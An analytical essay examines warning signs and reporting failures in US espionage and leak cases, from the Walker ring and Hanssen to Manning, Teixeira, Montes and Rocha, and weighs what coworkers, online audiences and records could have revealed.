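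A former spouse can be the best witness but also the easiest to dismiss. Barbara Walker knew far more than any colleague did, but an agent who had heard many stories from angry former spouses had some reason to doubt hers. Family ties can also keep people quiet. Walker did not know that her son Michael, a sailor, had joined the spy ring, and she later said she would not have called the FBI if she had known.

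According to Wood and Marshall-Mies, colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, another Navy member of the ring, knew that he took classified papers home and kept some in his locker. They had also watched him copy traffic from a sensitive line that he had no permission to monitor. They assumed he was keeping up with his work, so none of them reported him before his arrest. These were security violations of the kind that people in the focus groups said they would certainly report.

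Whitworth himself nearly exposed the ring. In 1984 he sent the FBI anonymous letters offering information about a spy network, then changed his mind. The FBI did not identify him as the writer until after it had arrested Walker.

### Jonathan Pollard's coworker

Reporting worked much better in the case of Jonathan Pollard, a civilian analyst in Navy intelligence who began passing documents to Israel in 1984. His supervisor already had doubts about him because he had lied about his dealings with another government agency, was late with his work, and asked for so many Top Secret documents that the clerk who logged them found it a burden. Wood and Marshall-Mies report that the supervisor concluded Pollard was a bad employee and decided to get rid of him, but did not suspect a security problem.

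Then a coworker reported seeing Pollard leave the building late on a Friday afternoon with a package of Top Secret material and get into a car with his wife. The report changed how the supervisor saw the earlier behavior. Investigators confirmed that Pollard was regularly removing large quantities of secret documents, and the FBI arrested him in November 1985.

Pollard's coworker had seen a specific act that was hard to explain away, and the supervisor already had reasons to take it seriously. If the coworker had not reported the package, the supervisor might just have moved Pollard to another job. Sarbin thought that watching colleagues rarely reveals anything useful about their readiness to spy, but even he treated Pollard as one of the exceptions.

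But the spying had gone on for well over a year before the report ended it, and there had been earlier chances to stop Pollard. The CIA had turned him down for a job in the late 1970s after he admitted using drugs, and the Navy hired him without learning of this. The Navy was later concerned enough about his judgment to take away some of his access, but then restored it. These warnings were already in government files and did not depend on a coworker noticing anything.

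### Robert Hanssen's relatives and managers

Hanssen's family had reasons to suspect him long before the FBI did. He first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence in 1979. His wife caught him with suspicious papers soon afterward, and he told her he had been tricking the Soviets with worthless information. She urged him to see a priest, and he promised to stop. Nobody told the FBI, and in 1985 he began spying again, this time for the KGB.

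After Hanssen's arrest in 2001, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) reviewed more than 368,000 pages of material and conducted more than 200 interviews, including with his colleagues, supervisors, friends and family. The inquiry covered warnings the FBI had received from its own employees, one from a relative of Hanssen and others about his use of computers.

Mark Wauck, an FBI agent in Chicago and the brother of Hanssen's wife, heard in 1990 that there was a large amount of unexplained cash in the Hanssens' house. He also knew that the FBI was looking for a spy and that Hanssen had once talked about retiring to Poland, which had been part of the Soviet bloc. He told his supervisor that Hanssen might be the spy, but the supervisor took no action.

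Wauck's report was the kind that the pamphlets are meant to encourage. He knew Hanssen well, recognized that the signs formed a pattern, and reported it even though doing so could hurt his sister's family. None of his facts proved that Hanssen was spying, but the FBI could have checked the cash against Hanssen's salary and bank records. Hanssen kept working for the KGB until the end of 1991.

In the early 1990s Hanssen broke into the computer of a colleague in charge of counterintelligence work against Russia. He printed a classified document from it, took it to the colleague and said he was proving how insecure the system was. His managers accepted this explanation, which was believable because he knew a lot about computers, had complained about the FBI's security before and had reported the break-in himself. The colleague later suspected that Hanssen had been checking whether the FBI was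 investigating him.

In 1997 technicians found a password-cracking program on Hanssen's office computer. He said he had needed it to connect a color printer, and the FBI let him off with a warning. By then he had been on loan to the State Department for two years, with almost no supervision.

In 1993 Hanssen approached a Russian military intelligence officer in a parking garage, described himself as a disaffected FBI agent and offered him secrets. The officer drove away, and the Russian government, apparently suspecting a trap, protested to the United States. The FBI investigated but did not identify Hanssen.

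For years the FBI mainly suspected an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen in 2000, after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for material from the KGB's file on Hanssen, including a recording of his voice and a bag with his fingerprints.

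## Warning signs before leaks to online audiences

People who leak to online audiences often want others to know about it, at least under a username, whereas Robert Hanssen and the Russians who paid him had good reason to keep his spying secret. This difference changes which warning signs appear and who can see them.

### An audience in place of a handler

The psychologist Wilder described espionage as a mix of personality, crisis and opportunity, and *Why Spy Now?* (2017) applies the same three conditions to leakers. A spy's handler wants the secrets to keep coming without anyone noticing. Most leakers have no handler and are not paid. Some deal regularly with a journalist, who will try to protect them and check the material but will not manage their lives.

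Leakers are not paid, so some familiar warning signs are absent. They have no unexplained wealth and no need for secret meetings. Wilder thinks the main reward for many leakers is attention, which can be gratifying even when it is hostile or the leaker stays anonymous.

Leakers have no handler, which should make them less careful. Handlers try to stop their agents from showing off online, help them through crises, and reassure those who want a place in history that their work matters. Wilder therefore expects leakers, encouraged by their admirers, to disclose more and more until someone identifies them.

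Of the three conditions, opportunity has changed the most. John Walker had to find a Soviet embassy, but many news organizations now publish instructions for sending them documents anonymously. Wilder argues that the internet also makes the other two conditions worse. An immature person may not feel that a click has real consequences. Someone with moral doubts can find people online who will argue against those doubts. And a person absorbed in online life may neglect work, money and relationships, which can produce the kind of crisis that leads to betrayal.

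Wilder calls loneliness the psychological malady of the digital age and recommends that agencies hold more in-person events for employees. She also accepts that a lonely person may meet someone online who offers a balanced view and talks them out of doing anything illegal, so the effect of online companionship depends on what the other people say.

This account is plausible, but Wilder presents no data on leakers. The closest evidence she cites is a set of Canadian surveys in which people whose favorite online activity was trolling (upsetting strangers for fun) scored highest on narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. She also limits the article to self-serving people and treats whistleblowers separately, but it is often hard to tell which group a leaker belongs to.

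Many leakers may not fit Wilder's description. She discusses a 2013 Harvard Law Review article suggesting that senior officials tolerate leaks because they benefit from weak enforcement. If so, many leakers are successful people pursuing ordinary political aims, and prosecutors rarely charge them. The cases below are a small and unusual selection.

### Chelsea Manning

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst then known as Bradley Manning, was in obvious trouble at work before she leaked anything. In 2010 she sent hundreds of thousands of classified files from a base in Iraq to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. A court-martial convicted her in 2013. The Associated Press reports that she was sentenced to 35 years, which President Obama later cut to about seven.

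The Army's inquiry traced Manning's problems to Fort Drum, New York, where her unit prepared for deployment. Alexa O'Brien's *Investigations* (2012), a collection of press reports and court documents on the inquiry, describes her throwing chairs at colleagues and shouting at higher-ranking soldiers. Her direct supervisor, Kyle Balonek, advised against sending her to Iraq.

Manning's lawyers expected Balonek to testify that he had gone further. According to their summary, he told Master Sergeant Paul Adkins in June or July 2009 that Manning was struggling emotionally and was ill-suited to military service, and every month after that he brought up discharging her. But the lawyers had an interest in blaming the Army, and they could not question Balonek about this at the pretrial hearing because he invoked his right against self-incrimination.

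Jaffe and Nakashima report in *Specialist Advised Not to Deploy Bradley Manning* that a mental health specialist at Fort Drum separately recommended that Manning not deploy. The recommendation was not binding, because a soldier's immediate commanders make the final decision. Anonymous officials told reporters that the commanders were short of intelligence analysts and hoped to deal with Manning's disciplinary problems in Iraq, but that once there, each assumed someone else was doing so.

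Some of the warnings did not reach all of the brigade's leaders. One was expected to testify that he had never heard of any effort to keep Manning from deploying and believed her problems had started in Iraq, according to *Witness*, another page in O'Brien's archive. He did not know that Adkins had advised her to seek help from the mental health service.

Balonek and the specialist thought Manning was unfit to deploy. They were not trying to predict a leak, but acting on their concern would have kept her away from the files she took. The proposal to move Aldrich Ames could have worked the same way.

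Manning's behavior got worse in Iraq. Shaw and Sellers, who apply the critical pathway to her case in a 2015 article, mention that she reacted violently to counseling about her performance. Balonek found her curled up on a conference room floor, rocking back and forth. In April 2010 she emailed Adkins a letter titled "My problem" about her struggle with her gender, along with a photograph of herself dressed as a woman. According to the Associated Press report *Boss*, Adkins admitted that he did not immediately tell his commanders. Captain Steven Lim, who ran the intelligence section, said Adkins had not told him about the email.

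One night in May 2010 Manning punched Jihrleah Showman, another soldier in the section. ABC News' *Witness Describes Manning's Erratic, Violent Behavior* (2011) reports that Showman had earlier found Manning in a fetal position and warned the night supervisor to expect another incident. The Army punished Manning and moved her out of the unit. By then she had been sending files to WikiLeaks for about three months, so the most dramatic incident came too late to prevent the leak.

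Adkins and others had kept Manning in the job because they needed her. Court-martial documents described by The Washington Times (2013) show that supervisors hoped therapy would control her outbursts. Shaw and Sellers note that the Army took away her weapon but let her keep her access to classified information. Her supervisors had apparently recognized a risk of violence without considering what else she might do.

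Manning's outbursts were a good reason to worry about her, but they gave little indication that she would leak. Shaw and Sellers list two facts that were more closely related to her eventual offense. The Army had reprimanded her for a security violation, posting a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility, and she had been in contact with hackers before she enlisted. The contacts are weaker evidence than the video, because many people who are good with computers know hackers.

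Manning told people online much more than she told the Army. She first tried to interest two news organizations in her material. After turning to WikiLeaks, she chatted almost daily with a contact there whom she did not know in person. In a 2013 statement to the court-martial, she said she had looked forward to these conversations because she had no close friends in her section and felt she could be herself. By then she saw the friendship as artificial and thought she had valued it more than the contact did.

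This resembles Wilder's description of a lonely person who finds company online. But the friendship developed after Manning had begun sending files, so it may have encouraged her to continue without being the reason she started.

In May 2010 Manning also told Adrian Lamo, a well-known hacker she did not know, what she had done and how isolated she felt. Lamo reported her to the authorities, who arrested her within days.

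The Army eventually took action against 15 people. It demoted Adkins for failing to deal with Manning's problems and sent Lim a letter of admonishment. An officer responsible for computer security received a letter because nobody had properly certified the facility where Manning worked.

### Gender identity is not a warning sign

Shaw and Sellers wrongly list "gender identity disorder" among Manning's predispositions. Being transgender is not a warning sign of leaking or espionage, and they offer no evidence that it is. Two years before their article appeared, American psychiatrists replaced the diagnosis with gender dysphoria, which refers to the distress that some transgender people feel.

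Much of the pressure on Manning came from having to hide her situation. In 2010 the military excluded transgender people and openly gay people. Showman testified that Manning was afraid to tell behavioral health specialists the truth because they might remove her from the Army. Like Thomas Cavanagh, who hid his debts from clearance investigators, she had a strong reason to conceal a problem from the people who might have helped.

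Only the assault was misconduct, but some accounts of the case treat the photograph as the same kind of evidence. The Washington Times, for example, mentions the two together as things that did not cost Manning her clearance. Managers who treated gender identity as a security problem would place innocent people under suspicion and make some of them less willing to see a counselor.

### Jack Teixeira

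Jack Teixeira worked on computers for the 102nd Intelligence Wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He needed a Top Secret clearance to repair workstations that held classified intelligence, but his job did not involve reading it. According to *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, he began sharing that intelligence in about January 2022 on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. Much of the intelligence he shared concerned the war in Ukraine.

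An earlier warning about Teixeira concerned violence rather than leaks. In March 2018 his high school suspended him after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails and guns at the school and make racial threats. He said he had been discussing a video game, but other students disputed this. The local police refused him a firearms card because of the remarks, according to the *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023). When he applied again in 2020, he cited his position of trust in the government as a reason to let him have a gun.

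Prosecutors also found violent messages from 2022 and 2023. Teixeira wrote in one that he would like to kill a large number of people, and asked in another which rifle would be easiest to fire from the back of an SUV. He had also used his government computer to look up several mass shootings. The messages and searches were good reason to worry about violence, but they are much weaker evidence that someone will leak documents. Prosecutors were using them to argue to a judge that he was too dangerous to release.

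The signs at work were more specific. In *United States v. Teixeira*, Judge Indira Talwani (2023) cites three Air Force memos (September 2022, October 2022 and February 2023) showing that Teixeira's superiors had caught him taking notes on classified intelligence and reading material unrelated to his job, and had cautioned him against "deep dives" into it.

In the September incident, he wrote on a small piece of paper, and nobody checked what it said or whether he destroyed it. In October he drew attention by asking very specific questions at an intelligence briefing. His superiors told him to stop, but they also suggested that he might retrain for a job in intelligence. They seem to have taken him for a keen young airman interested in the wrong subject. That would usually be the right explanation, but it became harder to believe each time he ignored an instruction.

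The Air Force Inspector General, who investigated the unit separately from the criminal case, found that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain knew of as many as four incidents that they should have reported. Some had deliberately withheld the full details because they feared security officials would overreact. Supervisors in the PERSEREC focus groups had described the same fear twenty years earlier.

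Teixeira's supervisors knew that he was reading and writing down intelligence he did not need. However, the Inspector General found no evidence that they knew he was disclosing it, Stars and Stripes (2023) reports.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*, the Inspector General believed that a full report would have shortened the leak by several months. The dates support this. Teixeira had been sharing intelligence for about eight months when his superiors wrote the first of three memos in September 2022, and he kept his access for another seven. Cutting off his access then could have prevented roughly the second half of the leak, but the first half had happened before any memo was written.

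His online audience knew far more. Teixeira disclosed government information on at least three Discord servers, one of which had at least 150 users, some of whom said they lived abroad. He acknowledged the material was secret and wrote that he was "breaking a ton" of rules on unauthorized disclosure. He also invited people to ask for intelligence about their own countries. Between November 2022 and early April 2023, he sent 40,000 messages on Discord, about 250 a day.

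None of these people is known to have told the authorities while the leak was going on. They were in the chat group because they enjoyed his company or his information, and reporting him would have ended both. Some may also have doubted that the documents were real. Unlike a coworker who sees a colleague take papers home, a teenager or a foreigner in a chat group has no duty to report a leak.

Teixeira's disclosures grew as Wilder would expect. At first he wrote down details at work and typed them out at home. As he became bolder, he printed whole documents on a rarely used printer at the base, PC Gamer reports, and posted photographs of them. But in March 2023, about a month before his arrest, he told the group that he had decided to stop his updates. If Teixeira meant what he wrote, Wilder's prediction that leakers carry on until someone unmasks them is too strong.

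There is little sign of a crisis in Teixeira's case. He had about $19,000 in assets, half of it in guns, and no known debt problem. Prosecutors said he wanted to feed his ego and impress anonymous friends. His lawyers described him as autistic and isolated, and said he wanted to educate his friends so that misinformation would not mislead them, according to WBUR (2024). Each side had a reason to choose its version, but they agree that he leaked for the people in the chat.

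Isolation and autism are not much use as warning signs, though. Many young men spend most of their free time online with friends they have never met, and nearly all of those with clearances keep the government's secrets.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, the same number as the Army had after Manning's leaks. It removed Colonel Sean Riley from command of the wing. Others received non-judicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a trial, according to WBUR (2023). Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts in March 2024. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*, Talwani sentenced him that November to 15 years in prison, four more than his lawyers had asked for, and told him it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him.

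### Edward Snowden, Reality Winner and Asif Rahman

Edward Snowden showed his employers far fewer warning signs. He copied the surveillance documents while working as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that he had argued heatedly by email with a supervisor in June 2012 over computer updates. He added a senior executive to the email thread, received a reprimand, and began downloading documents in bulk about two weeks later.

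Snowden has said instead that his breaking point came in March 2013, when the director of national intelligence misled Congress about surveillance. The downloads began about eight months earlier, so the testimony cannot explain why he started collecting documents, although it may explain why he released them. The reprimand is not a satisfactory explanation either, because quarrels over software updates are common and he had serious objections to the programs he exposed.

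In a 2009 online chat, writing under a username, he had angrily condemned people who leaked secrets to newspapers. A manager who found the chat would have wrongly considered him unusually safe.

Reality Winner, a former Air Force linguist, worked for an NSA contractor in Georgia. In May 2017 she printed a classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to The Intercept, a news website. Her father had died the previous December, which would count as a stressor under Herbig's six-month rule. Almost no warning signs were visible at work until the FBI checked who had printed the report. Of the six people who had, only Winner had emailed The Intercept from her work computer.

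Winner had openly criticized President Trump online and told her sister in private messages that she hated America. A judge later mentioned her "antipathy toward the United States" when refusing to release her before trial, and she was eventually sentenced to five years and three months. But millions of Americans criticize their president, and people say things to a sister that they do not mean literally. Without the printed report, her messages would have shown only an employee with strong opinions.

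On October 17, 2024, the CIA analyst Asif Rahman printed two Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran. He copied them at home and sent them to people who weren't authorized to see them. The documents were on social media the next day. He pleaded guilty in January 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison that June.

Prosecutors said Rahman deleted and rewrote journal entries after the leak to hide his opinions on US policy. If they are right, the clearest evidence of his motive was in private writing no colleague or online audience would have read. He had also taken classified documents home on other occasions since the spring of 2024, so a bag search might have caught him months earlier.

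### What each audience could see

The table compares the five cases. "None known" means that the public record does not show one, though there may have been one.

| | Manning | Teixeira | Snowden | Winner | Rahman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Severe distress, before and during the leak | None known | None known | Father's death five months earlier | Unclear |
| Grievance | Anger at superiors and isolation in her section | No known quarrel at work | Dispute with managers; objections to surveillance | Anger at the president | Apparent disagreement with US policy |
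| Violation visible at work | Video of a secure facility; outbursts; assault | Notes on intelligence and reading unrelated to his job | Breach of the chain of command in an email dispute | None noticed beforehand | None noticed beforehand |
| Online talk | Told a WikiLeaks contact and Lamo | Told large groups of users | Condemned leakers years earlier | Political posts and private messages | None known |
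| Report made | Supervisor's warnings before the leak; Lamo's report after it | Memos inside the unit, with details withheld from security | None known | None known before the leak | None known before the leak |
| Response before the arrest or disclosure | Therapy; weapon removed; access kept | Told to stop; access kept | Reprimand for the email | None | None |

Only Manning was visibly in crisis at work before leaking. Teixeira's superiors saw the most relevant violations, but he had already been leaking for months. An employer looking for debt, drinking or a divorce would probably have missed Snowden, Winner and Rahman.

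Computer and printer records were more useful in these cases than impressions of character. Teixeira searched for hundreds of documents he did not need, Snowden downloaded in bulk, and Winner's printing helped identify her within weeks. Investigators can use these records without knowing why someone leaks. However, a leaker may need to print only one document, as Winner did, and that is normal work for an analyst.

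Monitoring employees' online lives would be a poor substitute. Monitors would have seen Teixeira's confessions if they had found the right private server. They would also have cleared Snowden and collected the lawful political opinions of many people like Winner. Wilder warns that employees resent surveillance they see as a means of control, and that such surveillance can weaken their loyalty and drive away independent-minded people.

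The people a leaker is most likely to tell about a leak are often strangers. Of these five cases, only Manning's came to the authorities' attention because a confidant chose to report it, and that confidant, Lamo, did so after Manning had sent the files.

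## Ideological spies with few signs of personal crisis

Edward Snowden, Reality Winner and Asif Rahman all seem to have had political reasons for leaking, and their employers had little warning. Similarly, a common view is that people who spy from conviction have fewer crises, debts and rule violations than people who spy for money or revenge, and therefore go undetected longer. This is plausible because a spy who refuses payment has no sudden wealth to explain, and one who believes in the work has good reason to keep a clean record. If the view is right, a security office that looks for troubled employees will miss some of the most damaging spies.

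The published counts don't show whether ideological spies last longer than those who spy for money. Jaros and colleagues recorded ideology as a motive for 25 of their 83 people and divided loyalty for nine. Eleven of the 83 spied for more than ten years, including Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba out of conviction, and Theresa Squillacote, a Pentagon lawyer who did the same for East Germany. But John Walker and Robert Hanssen, who took money, also spied for a long time, about two decades each.

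Squillacote's case is also weak evidence that ideological spies lead untroubled lives. According to the appeals court that upheld her conviction in 2000, FBI behavioral specialists had described her depression and emotional vulnerability, and the FBI used their advice to plan the sting that caught her.

In 2018 PERSEREC asked whether the warning signs differ between ideological and other offenders, and no published study appears to have answered. Jaros and colleagues count how many people had each motive and how many showed each sign, but not how many with each motive showed each sign. For example, the 32 people whose behavior someone noticed before the arrest could include all 25 ideological offenders or none.

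People who spy only from conviction are also rare. In Herbig's broader category of divided loyalties, only 20 of 65 people had no other motive. The other 45 had additional motives, such as money or recognition, so they may have shown the same signs as other spies. Herbig also counts 24 people who acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment.

Long spying careers may have more to do with the recruiter than with the spy's motive. Herbig and Wiskoff found that authorities intercepted about a quarter of 150 spies on their first attempt, but that all except one of those recruited by a foreign intelligence service passed information. A professional service can train a recruit and arrange safe meetings, while a volunteer may be caught in a sting. Montes and two of the other best-known ideological spies, Kendall Myers and Victor Manuel Rocha, all worked for Cuba, whose service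 generally recruits through ideology instead of money. Their long careers may therefore reflect how well Cuba handles its spies.

### How Cuba recruited Ana Montes

The fullest public official account of Montes is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). The reviewers studied more than 40 transcripts of her post-arrest debriefings, interviewed 78 current and former officials, and spoke to Montes. The government removed large parts of the review before releasing it, including most of the material on her childhood and health, so readers of the public version cannot rule out a private crisis.

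In the early 1980s Montes worked at the Justice Department and took graduate classes on Latin America at Johns Hopkins University. She was outraged that the United States supported the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and told her classmates so. In the summer of 1984 a classmate who was working for Cuban intelligence asked her to meet some friends who needed Spanish news articles about Nicaragua translated into English. At a dinner in New York that December, she agreed without hesitation to help Nicaragua by working with a Cuban intelligence officer. She secretly traveled to Cuba the following March.

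Her political views made her a good target for the Cubans but would have been a poor warning sign, because most of the students and professors around her shared them. Unlike them, she agreed to help Cuba, but only the Cubans and the classmate could have known that.

Montes realized she needed a job with better access to secrets about Nicaragua. She applied to several agencies and in September 1985 joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyzes foreign militaries for the Pentagon. During plea negotiations her lawyer said the Cubans had directed her to the DIA and helped with her application, but Montes always denied this. She knew the DIA, unlike the CIA, did not require applicants to take a polygraph. She later took one as an employee and passed.

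She was an excellent analyst, and her supervisors gave her difficult assignments. She won a civilian service award in 1990, and George Tenet, then deputy director of central intelligence, later presented her with one of the highest honors for intelligence officers. She described her working conditions as superb. After Nicaraguans voted the left-wing government out in 1990, she looked for a way to work on Cuba instead and succeeded in 1993.

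Her methods left little for anyone to notice. She memorized information at work and wrote it down later, and she never took a classified document out of the building. She assumed the DIA could trace her computer use, so she searched only for subjects she could justify as part of her job. She also told the Cubans that she would not try to get secrets outside her area. Every two or three weeks she met a handler, usually in a restaurant near a Washington subway station. She lived in a modest condominium and said she would have refused any payment for her work.

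### False statements and a question about loyalty

When Montes was moving to the DIA, however, one official suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed US policy on Nicaragua. An investigator asked her about this in June 1986, and she answered, correctly, that she had a constitutional right to criticize her government. Afterward she realized that she had to be much more careful about expressing her opinions. The interview may therefore have helped to hide the only visible sign closely related to her motive.

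The same background investigation found that she had falsified information, apparently by claiming a master's degree that Johns Hopkins did not award until 1988, after she had paid a debt to the university. Security staff thought the personnel office should consider dismissing her, but officials could not agree whether this was a security problem or a personnel problem, and nobody took formal action.

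In 1991, during a routine reinvestigation, Montes admitted to another false statement. She had told the DIA that an incident, apparently involving drugs, took place in 1979, when it had happened in 1982, while she was working for the Justice Department. Officials reviewing her case worried that she tended to "twist the truth", but noted that the lie was six years old and renewed her access. Five colleagues and supervisors had spoken well of her.

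A few months later Montes asked for her own security file under the Privacy Act. She photographed the investigators' reports and gave them to the Cubans. The request was legal, and she had handled similar requests in her job at the Justice Department, so it did not look strange.

The best-known ideological spy in these studies did have an old debt and a history of false statements. These were a good reason to question her honesty, and acting on the false statements in 1986 would have stopped her within a year of her joining the agency. But nothing in them indicated that she was working for Cuba, and many applicants who lie about an embarrassing incident are not spies.

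### The colleague who reported her in 1996

On February 24, 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group based in Florida. The day before, US officials had met a delegation just back from Cuba, where it had talked to military and political officials. Montes had arranged the meeting. A representative of the think tank that organized the trip then told the press that the United States shared the blame for the shootdown.

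One of Montes's colleagues thought this was too much of a coincidence. He suspected that Cuban intelligence had arranged the events to influence American opinion and that Montes had helped. He also knew that she opposed US policy on Cuba. In April 1996 he reported his concerns to the DIA.

A DIA investigator interviewed Montes in November, seven months later. She first assumed it was part of a routine reinvestigation. When she realized it was about the shootdown, she relaxed and answered every question satisfactorily. Other officials who knew about the meeting confirmed what she said, and the investigator could not substantiate the colleague's allegations.

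The colleague suspected the right person, but his theory concerned a single event, so the investigator could check how the meeting had come about without learning anything about her secret contacts with Cuba. By the following March, officials had also completed a separate routine reinvestigation and found nothing of concern. In May 1997 Montes gained access to another restricted program, and she remained at the DIA for more than four years after that.

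The decisive information came through an FBI search for an unidentified Cuban agent inside the US government, which had begun by 1998. The FBI first thought the agent most likely worked for the CIA. One clue was that the agent had traveled to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay. In the fall of 2000, DIA investigators realized that Montes matched the description. One of them, Scott Carmichael, remembered interviewing her in 1996, so the colleague's report did eventually help. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, and a judge later sentenced her to 25 years in prison. A Defense Department counterintelligence official told the department's Office of Inspector General that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky."

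### Can the critical pathway explain Montes?

Shaw and Sellers think Montes fits their model. They count her travel as a predisposition. She spent many summers in Puerto Rico, where her father was an outspoken supporter of independence, and a year of college in Madrid, where they say Cuban intelligence may have recruited her. Their examples of concerning behavior are that she reportedly left an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis and that she alienated other specialists in her field.

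The travel is weak evidence, because many Americans have family in Puerto Rico or have studied in Spain. The suggestion about Madrid also conflicts with the account of the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, which had access to her debriefings and dates her recruitment to 1984, about six years after her time in Spain.

The colleague who reported Montes told the story about the Pentagon secondhand. By his account, she took a phone call on the day after the shootdown, became visibly agitated and left at 8 p.m., two hours early. Montes said she was exhausted and left between 8 and 10 p.m. She had reached the Pentagon at about 11 a.m., after starting the day at her own office. Leaving after at least nine hours there would not normally look suspicious.

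Her difficult relations with colleagues are better documented. Some called her "la otra", Spanish for "the other" or "the outsider", behind her back. She avoided office gatherings and could be emotional and unyielding about Latin America. But Montes cultivated a reputation for being aloof, and she said that she had sacrificed a normal life, so her isolation may have been partly a result of her spying. Plenty of innocent analysts are also unsociable and stubborn.

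Her personality is a better argument for the critical pathway. Government analysts who studied the case after her arrest attributed her decision partly to "an immature, self-serving personality aimed at retaliation against authority". Jim Popkin reported in *The Washington Post* in 2013 that her father had been violent and that she had panic attacks and depression in the late 1990s. If so, she was more troubled than she seemed. But the panic attacks came after more than a decade of spying, so they cannot explain why she began.

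Probably no one could have recognized this personality beforehand. When the FBI investigated Montes in 1980, before she spied, people who knew her described her as loyal, very moral and compassionate. After her arrest, investigators found in her cubicle a quotation from Shakespeare's *Henry V* about a king who secretly learns what his enemies are planning. She said that it referred to her double life, but a coworker would have seen it only as a line from a play.

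Shaw and Sellers themselves warn that hindsight can make the signs look obvious when they were not. Her case is compatible with the critical pathway, but mainly because the pathway's categories are broad enough to include ordinary travel and unpopularity.

### Kendall Myers and Ben-Ami Kadish

Kendall Myers was a State Department analyst who spied for Cuba with his wife, Gwendolyn. Herbig reports that they spied for three decades out of commitment to the Cuban revolution and took no money. According to the FBI, Myers visited Cuba in 1978 and praised Fidel Castro in his diary. A Cuban official recruited the couple about six months later, and the Cubans encouraged Myers to seek a job at the State Department or the CIA.

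His diary recorded what he thought of Castro, but it was private. Other people knew about the trip and some of his opinions. In a public lecture in 2006, he criticized US relations with Britain so sharply that the State Department disowned his remarks. The lecture had nothing to do with Cuba, and treating such criticism as a sign of espionage would have meant suspecting many outspoken academics.

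His computer use was more revealing. Myers specialized in Europe, but the FBI found that he had viewed more than 200 intelligence reports about Cuba in roughly his last year at work. Unlike Montes, he could not easily have explained viewing them as part of his job. But by then he had been spying for more than 25 years. He retired in 2007. The FBI arrested the couple in 2009 after an undercover operation, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison in 2010.

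Myers is not a clear example of a spy without a crisis either. Press reports after his arrest said that, before his recruitment, he had killed a teenager in a 1975 car accident and divorced soon afterward. These events may have had nothing to do with his recruitment, since his stated reasons were political, but they show how easily researchers who label a spy "ideological" can overlook troubles they would have counted in another spy.

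Ben-Ami Kadish, a mechanical engineer at an Army weapons center in New Jersey, is closer to the popular picture of an ideological spy. He grew up in British-ruled Palestine, fought for Israel's independence and served in the US military. From 1979 to 1985 an Israeli official requested classified documents by title, and Kadish took them home from the center's library for the official to photograph. Herbig lists roughly 150 documents, on subjects including nuclear weapons, a fighter jet and a missile defense system. Kadish took no money. He retired in 1990 and spent his time delivering meals and organizing religious events until the FBI arrested him in 2008.

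His background suggested that he cared about Israel, but many loyal Americans had similar backgrounds. Checking which documents he borrowed, and whether his work required them, would have been fairer and probably more useful.

### Victor Manuel Rocha

Rocha's case shows that political statements can mislead investigators. He joined the State Department in 1981, served at the US mission in Havana and on the National Security Council staff in the 1990s, and became ambassador to Bolivia. After leaving the State Department, he advised the US military command responsible for Latin America. In 2024 he admitted that he had secretly worked for Cuba for decades, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

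For years Rocha presented himself as a conservative and a firm opponent of Cuba. As ambassador to Bolivia in 2002, he publicly warned Bolivians that they could lose US aid if they elected the left-wing candidate Evo Morales. He later told an undercover FBI agent, whom he believed to be a Cuban representative, that he had created this conservative image as a cover. Anyone checking embassy staff for sympathy with Cuba would have considered him one of the least likely suspects.

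His career offered few other clues. Several of his postings gave him access to information that Cuba would have wanted, but they were also natural jobs for a Spanish-speaking diplomat who specialized in Latin America. Public court records contain little about what he passed to Cuba, so they do not show whether he looked at material he did not need for his job.

There was at least one direct warning. The Associated Press reported that in 2006 a Cuban defector told Félix Rodríguez, a former CIA officer, that Rocha was a spy. Rodríguez did not believe it, partly because of Rocha's apparent politics, but said he passed the tip on to the CIA, which was also skeptical. Rocha's public opinions had protected him from the kind of specific information that later exposed other spies.

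### Nathan Laatsch

The FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a 28-year-old computer specialist at the DIA, in May 2025. He worked with the office responsible for detecting insider threats. This is the FBI's account from when it charged him, not a court's finding.

In March 2025, according to the FBI, someone emailed a friendly foreign government, offered it classified information, and said he did not share the values of the Trump administration. The FBI learned of the offer, and an agent posing as a representative of that government replied. Over about three days, Laatsch then copied classified information by hand onto a notepad at his desk, hid the pages in his clothing, and left a storage device in a park in northern Virginia. He also asked for citizenship in the foreign country.

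If the allegations are true, his motive was largely political, and the FBI caught him within about three months of the email. Montes, Myers and Rocha spied for much longer before they were caught. This difference fits the idea that spies last longer when a competent service recruits and trains them, although one case cannot establish it.

His job may have taught him which behavior would attract attention, and writing by hand avoids the electronic record that printing or copying a file would leave. The FBI says it saw him taking the notes, but by then it already knew about the offer. To anyone who didn't know about the offer, an employee writing on a notepad would look normal.

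### Political statements, chosen postings and unneeded access

A spy with no obvious crisis can still show three kinds of sign. One is an open statement of loyalty to another country or cause. Jaros and colleagues found that 19 of their 83 people (23%) had said or done something that showed allegiance to another country. Their examples include plans to defect, so some of these acts were probably part of the crime. Political criticism is lawful and a much weaker sign than a plan to defect. Investigators who ask about it can teach a spy to keep quiet, as they did with Montes. A spy can also claim to believe the opposite, as Rocha did.

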